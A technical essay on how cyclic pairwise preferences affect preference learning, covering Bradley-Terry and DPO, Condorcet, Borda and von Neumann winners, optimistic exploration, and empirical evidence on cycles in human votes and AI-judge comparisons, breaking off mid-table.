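# Cyclic preferences and what optimistic exploration in preference learning converges to

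## Preferences, rewards and exploration

In preference learning, a machine learning system learns from comparisons between pairs of options. For example, a person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and from many such picks the system learns which answers to give. Developers use this method to turn raw language models into assistants. It also suits search engines, because user feedback is considerably more reliable as a comparison than as a grade (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, 2015).

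Comparisons, unlike grades, can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There may then be no best option. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work models comparisons in a way that rules out such cycles. Cycles matter a lot for algorithms that explore by deliberately trying options that could still turn out to be best, because if no option is best, it isn't obvious which options they will end up choosing.

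### The table behind the comparisons

For each pair of options, a preference matrix gives the probability that the first wins a comparison with the second. Outcomes can vary because judges disagree or because a single judge wavers. The entries for (A, B) and (B, A) add up to 1, and each option's entry against itself is 0.5. "A beats B" on its own means that A wins more than half the time.

The simplest version of the learning problem is the dueling bandit, which Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul survey in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018). In each round, the learner picks two options from a fixed list and observes which one wins. The learner can't see the matrix of win probabilities, so it has to estimate the matrix from these results.

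For a language model, the options are all the possible responses to a prompt. A table comparing them all would be too large to write out, so the theory works with policies, which are distributions over responses. A language model is a policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines the preference for one policy over another as the average probability that a response drawn from the first beats a response drawn from the second.

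### How a policy can stand in for a reward

The usual shortcut is to suppose that each response y has a scalar reward r(y). The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, converts two rewards into a win probability:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The log-odds of winning equal the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of about 1.1 gives odds of 3 to 1.

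Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits rewards of this kind to a dataset of comparisons and then trains the model to earn a high reward. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, and a penalty discourages moving far from it. The policy π that RLHF looks for maximises

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses from π, and the KL weight β is the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

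This maximisation has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it means summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model, so the formula looks useless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving it for the reward:

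r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry only ever uses differences between rewards, so when two responses to the same prompt meet, the term cancels. What remains is a win probability written entirely in terms of the policy. Choosing the policy that makes the observed outcomes most likely then gives the DPO loss. For a comparison that response w won and response l lost, it is

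−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning step. Nor does the change of variables lose anything: Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function compatible with Bradley-Terry has an equivalent of this form, differing only by a constant for each prompt.

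A small case makes it concrete. Give three responses S, T and U the rewards log 9, log 3 and 0. Their preference matrix (the row's chance of beating the column) is then:

| | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| T | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| U | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy plays S, T and U with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. This policy is enough to recover the preference matrix. For example, the log-ratio of S to T is log 3, so S is preferred to T with probability σ(log 3) = 0.75. Halving β changes the policy's probabilities to 81/91, 9/91 and 1/91, but the implied preferences stay the same, because the log-ratio of S to T is now log 9, and multiplying it by β = 1/2 gives log 3 again. As β approaches zero, the probability of playing S approaches 1.

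### Four situations

All of this depends on the comparisons being consistent with a single set of rewards. Multiplying the odds around any loop of options tests this. Under Bradley-Terry, the product must be 1 for every loop, because the differences in rewards cancel. In the matrix above, the odds are 3 for S over T, 3 for T over U and 1/9 for U over S, which multiply to 1. Comparisons can fail this test without containing a cycle, and a cycle does not rule out a best option. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) separates four situations, and the S, T, U matrix illustrates the easy one, where Bradley-Terry holds.

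Preferences can also be transitive, so that the options line up in a consistent order, and still not fit Bradley-Terry. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two judges rank three responses S, T, U and three judges rank them U, S, T:

| | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| T | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| U | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

U beats both rivals and S beats T, so the order is U, S, T. Because S always beats T and U beats S, Bradley-Terry would require U to beat T every time, but U wins only 60% of the time. A reward function still exists in a weaker sense, since any numbers that put U above S above T get the direction of every comparison right. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, such a reward function exists exactly when there is no cycle. But fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to this population gives the highest reward to S, which has the best average ranking. A fully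 optimised RLHF policy with a vanishing KL weight would then always answer S, even though most judges prefer U to S. So a reward model can fail to rank the majority's favourite first even when there is no cycle.

Then there are cycles that don't matter for finding a winner. A cycle is a set of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. Another of Liu and colleagues' matrices contains both:

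| | S | T | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| T | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| U | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| V | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Among four responses, S beats T, T beats U, U beats S, and V beats all three. Because of the cycle, no reward function can order all four, but there is still a single best response, V, for a learner to find. A response that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. *ANACONDA* (2022) notes that every total ordering has one, but that preference matrices with a Condorcet winner form a much larger class than those with a total ordering.

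The hard case is the one with no Condorcet winner. Another of Liu and colleagues' results shows that, without ties, this case always involves a cycle. Cycles can arise even when every individual's preferences are consistent. If a third of a population ranks three responses A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. How often measured judgments form such cycles is an empirical question. For illustrating the theory, a lopsided preference matrix is more instructive than this even three-way split.

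### One cycle, three kinds of winner

Let A beat B with probability 0.9, B beat C with 0.6, and C beat A with 0.7. Multiplying the odds round the loop gives 9 × 1.5 × 7/3 = 31.5, nowhere near 1. This is the running example, and here is the full matrix together with three ways of scoring each response:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Borda score | Options beaten | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
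| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 | 1/7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1 | 2/7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 4/7 |

The Borda score is an option's average win rate against the others, each weighted equally. It is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60 for A, (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35 for B and (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 for C, so A is the Borda winner. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. Here each option beats exactly one other, so all three tie.

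The von Neumann winner is a random choice among options that wins at least half the time against every option. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to dueling bandits for cases where no Condorcet winner exists. It comes from a game in which two players each name a response and the preference matrix gives each player's chance of winning. The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least an even chance. That strategy is the von Neumann winner, so one always exists. If both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always chooses it.

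Working out the weights in the example takes two lines. Against A, the mixture loses ground through B, which falls 0.4 short of one half, and gains it through C, which is 0.2 above. To break even, C needs twice the weight of B. Against B, the mixture gains 0.4 through A and loses 0.1 through C, so C needs four times the weight of A. That gives 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Checking the win rates:

- against A: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7)/7 = 3.5/7
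- against B: (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4)/7 = 3.5/7
- against C: (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5)/7 = 3.5/7

Each option wins exactly half the time against this mixture. A, the Borda winner, gets the least weight. Its high average comes from beating B by a wide margin, which counts for less against an opponent who mostly plays C. In a three-way cycle like this one, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large margin over B gives C a weight of 4/7.

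Dudík and colleagues construct a more extreme disagreement, a five-option matrix in which one option is both the Borda and the Copeland winner but has zero probability under the von Neumann winner. Such extremes seem to be rare in practice. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that the von Neumann winner gave positive weight to a Copeland winner in 99.94% of sampled preference matrices and to a Borda winner in about 78%. Copeland and Borda winners coincided in only about 51%.

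Averages depend on which other options are on the list, which is one reason to distrust them. If an exact copy of A is added to the running example, A's Borda score drops to 0.57 because A only ties with its copy, while C's rises to 0.60 because C beats both copies. C becomes the Borda winner and the sole Copeland winner. The equilibrium only splits A's probability of 1/7 between the copies. Dudík and colleagues raise this objection for policies, since a large class of policies may contain many identical ones. It seems at least as serious for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

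There is also a case for choosing the option with the highest average win rate, known as the Borda winner. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) describes an example in which the Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability 0.51, while the Borda winner beats the Condorcet winner with probability 0.49 and every other option with certainty. Many people would prefer the Borda winner in this example.

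This depends on the choice of comparator distribution, which is the distribution that the opposing response in each comparison comes from. The Borda score uses a uniform distribution over the other options. If the opponent always played C, the best reply in the running example would be B, which wins with probability 0.6. If the opponent played the equilibrium mixture, all three responses would do equally well.

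The duality gap measures how far a policy is from a Nash equilibrium of this game. In its simplest form, it is the best opponent's win rate against the policy minus one half. Always playing B has a gap of 0.4, since A beats it 90% of the time. Always playing A has a gap of 0.2, and always playing C has a gap of 0.1. A uniform mixture of the three has a smaller gap, about 0.07, and the von Neumann winner has a gap of zero. Two-player versions of the measure add both players' shortfalls, which doubles these numbers.

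For language models, the game usually also includes a KL penalty for each player. If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. A large β keeps that equilibrium close to the reference policy, and in the running example a small β brings it close to 1/7, 2/7, 4/7. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes the penalties in the matching measure of distance, defining a policy's suboptimality against an opponent as the shortfall of its win probability from one half, plus its own KL penalty and minus the opponent's.

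### Exploring on purpose

So far the matrix has been known, but a learner has to estimate it while choosing what to compare. The standard measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall of the learner's choices against a stated target. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the common version for dueling bandits, in which each round's regret is the average margin by which the best option beats the two options compared. In the four-response matrix above, where V is the best option, comparing S with T adds (0.03 + 0.02)/2 = 0.025 to the regret, and comparing V with itself adds nothing. The running example has no best option, so any regret guarantee for it has to name some other target.

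Under optimism in the face of uncertainty, a learner rates each option by the most favourable estimate consistent with the data and tries the one rated highest. Suppose one response has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons against a fixed baseline and another has won 4 of 10. A learner that goes by the averages sticks with the first, at 0.60 against 0.40, and may never try the second again. A 95% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality puts the first response's true win rate at no more than 0.64, but the second's could be as high as 0.83, so the optimistic learner tries the second. If the second's true rate is 0.5, its upper limit also falls to about 0.64 after roughly 90 comparisons, and the learner returns to the first after a modest loss. If its true rate is 0.7, the learner has found a better response.

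RUCB, a 2014 algorithm, applies the rule to a whole preference matrix. It keeps an upper estimate for every entry and treats an option as a candidate while all of that option's upper estimates are above one half, meaning that it could still be the Condorcet winner. In the running example, the candidate list eventually empties because the data show that A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B.

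Passive exploration instead collects comparisons only on responses that the current policy happens to produce. Online DPO, for example, samples two responses from the current policy, gets a label, adds the pair to the dataset and retrains. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that this can fail with just two possible responses. If the reference policy gives the better response a small enough probability, the learner may never sample it. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that Online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum on the KL-penalised objective for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Xie and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry preferences throughout, so cycles do not cause this failure. It motivates XPO, their optimistic variant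 of DPO.

"Optimistic" has a second, unrelated meaning in the same literature. Mirror descent is a family of methods that improve a strategy step by step using the gradient of its loss. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, study Optimistic Mirror Descent, which also uses a prediction of the next gradient to update the strategy. The simplest prediction is that the next gradient will equal the last one. When both players in a zero-sum game use this method, their strategies change slowly enough for the predictions to be good, and their average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of about log T/T over T rounds, compared with 1/√T for ordinary methods.

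That result applies to the average iterate, the mixture of all the policies produced along the way. A result for the last iterate, the final policy, needs a separate proof. The last iterate is more convenient for language models because, as Munos and colleagues point out, keeping every past policy takes a great deal of memory. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies the gradient-guessing method to language models. Its optimism consists of assuming that the next gradient is predictable. This doesn't require favourable estimates of untested responses, so an algorithm can be optimistic in this sense without deliberately exploring.

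## How often human judgments form cycles

A preference matrix can contain a cycle because one person's preferences are cyclic, or because a group's majority preferences are cyclic even though every member is consistent. An estimated matrix can also show a cycle that isn't there, when a few chance results put the estimated probability for a close pair on the wrong side of one half. If three options are evenly matched and chance alone decides which one comes out ahead in each pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will look cyclic. Any count of cycles therefore has to be compared with the number expected from noise alone.

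### One person's choices

Kenneth May, in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and none formed the opposite cycle. Random choices would have produced about 15 or 16 cycles, split roughly evenly between the two directions. So the evidence against pure chance is that all 17 cycles ran in the same direction, since chance alone could easily produce that many cycles.

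People produce this pattern if they pick whoever is better on two of the three traits, in effect taking a majority vote among the traits. X beats Y on intelligence and money, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and money. The students' combined choices formed the same cycle, with X beating Y by 39 to 23, Y beating Z by 57 to 5, and Z beating X by 33 to 29. But each student made each choice only once, so May couldn't tell whether the seventeen would have chosen the same way again.

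In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky built five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as shaded parts of a disc. The difference in chances is hard to see between neighbouring gambles, so the larger payoff is tempting, but it is obvious between the two extremes, where the safer gamble may look better. Someone who chooses this way prefers each gamble to the one with the next lower payoff, but prefers the gamble with the lowest payoff to the one with the highest. Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who leaned this way, and had each compare every pair 20 times.

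Each person's choice frequencies then form a small preference matrix. Tversky tested these matrices for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks one gamble over a second at least half the time, and the second over a third at least half the time, also picks the first over the third at least half the time. Most of the eight people violated this in the predicted direction. Because he had selected them for this tendency, the result shows that such people exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. Even their existence became less certain in 1985, when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more careful statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight.

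Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), made the deeper objection that a person's choice frequencies can form a cycle even if their preferences are never cyclic at any moment. Suppose someone switches between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, holding each a third of the time. Each choice follows a consistent ranking, but over many trials the choices form the same two-to-one cycle as those of the evenly split population described earlier. To rule out this explanation, a study must find frequencies that no mixture of rankings could produce.

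One test of whether choices fit a mixture of rankings looks at three options at a time. No ranking can agree with more than two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. With five options or fewer, data that pass this test for every triple, in both directions, always fit some mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a new version of Tversky's experiment with 18 people and found that mixtures fitted the choices of nearly all of them. They concluded that most apparent violations of transitivity in the literature reflect variability around transitive preferences.

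For psychology, this argument is a defence of human consistency. It helps a preference learner much less, because the learner has only the matrix to go on, and shifting moods can put a cycle there just as truly circular preferences can. The argument does limit how strong a cycle can be if it comes from consistent rankings, whether one person's or many people's. In a three-way cycle of this kind, the winning probabilities can't average more than two-thirds, so their sum can't exceed 2. The probabilities in the running example, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, add up to 2.2, so the cycle is too strong for any population of consistent judges to produce. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't explain the excess, since they pull every probability towards one half.

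In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani used response times to try to find cycles that noise can't explain. Their method assumes that people decide faster when the difference in value between the options is larger. Roughly, it infers a real preference for A over B if, for every time limit, people chose A more often than B within that limit. If A leads only among slow choices, the result is inconclusive.

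The shifting moods show why this helps. Suppose each ranking's first, second and third options have the values 3, 2 and 1. Two rankings favour A over B by one point, while B-C-A favours B by two. Choices for B are rarer but faster, so B is chosen more often than A within short time limits, and the method does not infer a preference for A. More generally, average differences in value must add up to zero around a loop, so a fixed scale of values plus noise can't pass the test on all three pairs in a cycle. In two datasets, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity did pass, and no model with a single scale of values plus noise can account for those.

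This seems to be the best evidence that some people have circular preferences, although it depends on the assumption about speed. But none of these experiments estimates how often cycles occur in ordinary judgments. May and Tversky designed their options to produce cycles, and choosing between gambles is very different from choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis.

### Majorities of consistent people

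Majority votes in a group can form cycles without any such design. Suppose three people each rank A, B and C at random, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each result needs at least two votes, or six in all. One person's ranking can support at most two of the results, so each person must support exactly two and each result must get exactly two votes. This happens only when the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one per person, and there are six ways to assign them. Another six combinations give the opposite cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. It rises to about 8.8% as the number of people grows.

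Real people don't rank at random, but the frequency of cycles doesn't depend much on which random model is used. Liu and colleagues instead randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six rankings, and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

Search engines provide data on much larger sets of options. A ranker is a program that decides the order of search results. In *Relative Confidence Sampling for Efficient On-Line Ranker Evaluation*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) sampled sets of rankers from a Microsoft dataset of 136. They compared two rankers by merging the rankers' results into one list and giving credit for the documents that a simulated user clicked. Sets with no Condorcet winner turned up regularly.

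Dudík and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing only the user. They replaced an idealised user who meticulously examines every document with one they consider more realistic, who is looking for general information on a broad topic. The probability that a set of rankers has a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the set grew, and they concluded that the assumption that one exists is too unreliable to be practical.

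Across more than a million sampled matrices, the von Neumann winner nearly always put its weight on either one ranker, as it does when there is a Condorcet winner, or three. It never used more than five, and used five in fewer than 0.03% of cases. So in these data, when there is no Condorcet winner, three rankers usually form a cycle at the top, and the learner can ignore the rest.

The weakness is that the clicks were simulated, using a formula based on relevance labels. Each ranker also orders documents by a single feature. Such specialised rankers probably do well on different queries, which makes cycles likely once the results are averaged. A company choosing between polished versions of one search engine might see fewer cycles.

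### Votes on AI-generated answers

To find a cycle among the answers to one prompt, researchers need at least three answers, a comparison of every pair, and enough judges per pair to tell which answer the majority prefers. Human preference data on language models rarely meet these conditions. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one, so each conversation yields a single pair.

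Direct counts of cycles in human comparisons of answers are therefore scarce, even where data are plentiful. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions, but the transitivity tests it reports are for AI judges. Its largest source couldn't have revealed a human cycle anyway, because it infers preferences from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It treats an answer as preferred to an earlier one if it ended up with a higher score, so the preferences within a thread are always transitive.

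Papers that propose ways of modelling cycles tend to cite older psychology and then build their own cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, cite Tversky's 1969 paper for the claim that human preferences are often cyclic, but test their model on synthetic cycles. They follow the approach of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on several criteria. Cycles are created by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. This yields four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. They are useful for checking whether a model can represent a cycle, but they can't show how often people produce cycles, because the cycles were built in.

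There is more evidence about whole models, where each entry in the matrix is one model's win rate against another over many prompts and users. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven such matrices of human votes:

| Votes on | Condorcet winner? | Models that break transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image (LMSYS) | yes | B, D and C (anonymised) |
| Text answers (LMSYS) | yes | none |
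| Vision tasks (LMSYS) | yes | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Search tasks (LMSYS) | yes | none |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | yes | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B-snoozy |
| Text-to-video (TigerLab) | yes | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2VTurbo |
| Text-to-image (TigerLab) | yes | none |

All seven matrices have a Condorcet winner, and four violate transitivity among the other models. In the first matrix, model A beats the seven others with win rates of 60% to 74%, while B beats D by 52% to 48%, D beats C by 52% to 48% and C beats B by 51% to 49%. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 votes on that pair. For the last three matrices in the table, a pair of models needed only one comparison to be included. Evenly matched triples look cyclic a quarter of the time, so some or all of these four violations could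 be noise.

The Chatbot Arena cycle also appears in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), but this isn't a replication because both papers use the same 33,000 conversations. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so there are about 170 conversations per pair on average, including ties. That gives a margin of error of at least seven percentage points in either direction. The three models in the cycle are also near the bottom of the ranking, so the cycle doesn't affect the choice of the best model.

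*Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site concentrates votes on models of similar strength, since those are the hardest to separate. This helps settle close contests, but it leaves other pairs with few votes, so some triples can't be checked for cycles.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, handles noise more carefully. From 57,477 Arena contests between 64 models, he dropped the ties (31%) and kept connected pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 of their 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes. He then split the log-odds into a part that a single score per model can explain and a remainder that circulates around loops. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the total variation. To estimate the effect of noise, he simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model 2,000 times. The remainder averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2%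 or more in under 1% of them.

So the votes depart from Bradley-Terry, but Xing's measure doesn't show how often they form cycles. It picks up both cycles and preferences that have a consistent order but don't fit Bradley-Terry, as in the earlier example with five judges.

The departure is also small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. The result is somewhat fragile. Counting ties as half a win for each side raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06, and adding sparsely compared pairs makes the effect statistically insignificant. The effect looked largest on coding prompts and was absent on mathematical ones, but each category had too few votes to be confident of this.

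Xing's own explanation is limited attention. In his model, the log-odds of choosing one answer equal a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in quality and the judge's attention to that pair. A subtle error can then make a much worse answer look about as good as its rival. Limited attention alone can't produce a majority cycle in this model, because without default tendencies every majority leans towards the better answer, if only slightly, and "better" is transitive. A cycle also needs defaults, such as a liking for fluent prose that wins whenever the difference in substance is hard to see. Tversky's gambles worked in much the same way, since the payoffs were easier to read than the chances. But as Xing points out, pooling votes across different prompts and users can also produce circular patterns, and the data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

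That pooling limits all the evidence on whole models. One model may be better at code, another at poetry and a third at medical questions, and their overall win rates can form a cycle even if every prompt has a clear best answer. Conversely, a model that wins overall may still produce candidate answers that form a cycle on some prompts, and a learner choosing between answers would encounter those cycles.

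### As the number of responses grows

With so few direct counts, the argument that cycles are common relies heavily on probability theory, and Liu and colleagues supply the main theorems. They show that, without ties, some reward function gets every majority preference right exactly when there is no cycle. A cycle rules out such a function because each response in it would need a higher reward than the next, so the first would need a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and eventually return to an earlier response, which would be a cycle. Assigning the unbeaten response the highest reward and repeating the process with the rest gives the required reward function.

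It is also enough to look for cycles of three. If the third response in a longer cycle beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, removing the second leaves a cycle that is one response shorter. Repeating this step always ends with a cycle of three.

To calculate how likely cycles are, Liu and colleagues assume that each judge has a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn independently of the other judges. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks the next from those left, and so on. With at least three judges, and weights that stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle is at least

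1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. As the number of responses grows, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain.

For three judges and uniformly random rankings, we can derive a bound of this form by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, and the groups are independent, so the chance that no group forms one is (17/18)^(n/3). With 30 responses, a cycle occurs at least 43% of the time, and with 300, at least 99.7% of the time. The true figures are higher because this calculation ignores triples with responses from more than one group.

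Liu and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely, though much more slowly. With three judges, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and with a large panel it falls nearly as fast as 1/n. For an exploring learner, the existence of a Condorcet winner matters more than the absence of cycles, because a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if one response beats them all.

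How well do the assumptions fit real responses, many of which are plainly better or worse than others? The constants in the Luce version depend on how far apart the weights are, and the effect is large. With three judges and three responses, the chance of a cycle is:

| Luce weights | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 5.6% |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 2.5% |
| 100 : 10 : 1 | 0.007% |

A Condorcet winner can also persist as many more responses are added. Suppose one response, the favourite, has weight 1,000 and every other response has weight 1. Each rival has about a three-in-a-million chance of winning over at least two of three judges. Even with 1,000 rivals, the chance that any of them beats the favourite is at most 0.3%. The theorem still holds, but it would take hundreds of thousands of rivals before we could expect one to beat the favourite.

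On the other hand, a language model can produce a vast number of responses to a prompt, many of them about equally good, and cycles among these are quite plausible. It is doubtful whether such cycles include the best responses, or whether picking the wrong member of one would do much harm.

A more basic limitation is the size of the panel. Under the Luce model, a random judge prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where the λs are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so the population's preferences have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel of judges can disagree with the population. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, they disappear when there are enough judges.

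With exactly equal weights they don't disappear, but the margins become tiny. A panel of 1,001 judges would typically split within a point or two of fifty-fifty. So the theorem is a strong result about small panels, such as committees, when the goal is to learn the panel's own majority preferences. In most preference datasets, the annotators are only a sample of the users whose preferences matter, and the theorem doesn't show that those users' preferences form cycles.

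In another respect, the model may understate the problem. Luce judges differ only by chance, whereas real people disagree in groups: some want short answers, some want thorough ones and some want a friendly tone. An even three-way split between such groups can create a cycle that adding more judges won't remove. How often real populations split like this has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the theorems.

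Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) come closest to measuring how often human judgments form cycles, in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained five reward models on a dataset of human ratings, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and took the majority preference of the five models on pairs of answers. For each prompt they compared 20 answers, five from each of four small language models. The majority preferences contained at least one cycle on 57% of the prompts.

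That is a lot, but far less than random rankings would give. If five voters rank answers at random, any three answers form a cycle 6.9% of the time. Twenty answers contain 1,140 triples, so random rankings would produce about 79 three-way cycles per prompt on average. But 43% of the prompts had no cycle of any length, and another third had between one and nine. The rankings from the five criteria are far more similar than the simplest version of the theory assumes.

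The votes also come from reward models rather than people. These models predicted the held-out human ratings correctly only 59% to 78% of the time, so some of the cycles may come from their errors. Pásztor and colleagues also count complexity and verbosity as faults and give all five criteria equal weight, which sets a preference for short, simple answers against a preference for helpful ones. A different choice of criteria could easily give a different figure. As with the rankings of whole models, a prompt can have a cycle and still have one answer that beats all the others, so 57% is an upper limit on the share of these prompts where an exploring learner would have no best answer to find.

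## How often AI judges form cycles

Language models now make many of the comparisons that developers use to rank or train models. A developer shows an AI judge a prompt and two answers and asks which answer is better. A judge that sees two answers side by side can form a cycle, while a scalar reward model can't on its own, because it scores each answer separately. The judge's verdict also often depends on which answer it sees first.

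### Cycles and near-ties

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. They used 20 models' answers to its 805 instructions and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked the judge to compare each pair of answers twice in each order, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie. They then measured how often the judge's three preferences within a set of three models were non-transitive.

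"Non-transitive" covers much more than cycles here. Each of the three pairs can end in a win, a loss or a tie, which makes 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these don't fit any ranking, even one that allows ties, but only two of the fourteen are cycles. In a typical non-cyclic violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Even a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly can produce this result. If three answers have rewards of 0.18, 0.09 and 0, each beats the next with probability 0.522, which counts as a tie, while the top answer beats the bottom one with probability 0.545, which counts as a win.

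Xu and colleagues also give the rates without the tie band, which are close to a pure count of cycles:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (lower two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
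| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (upper two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

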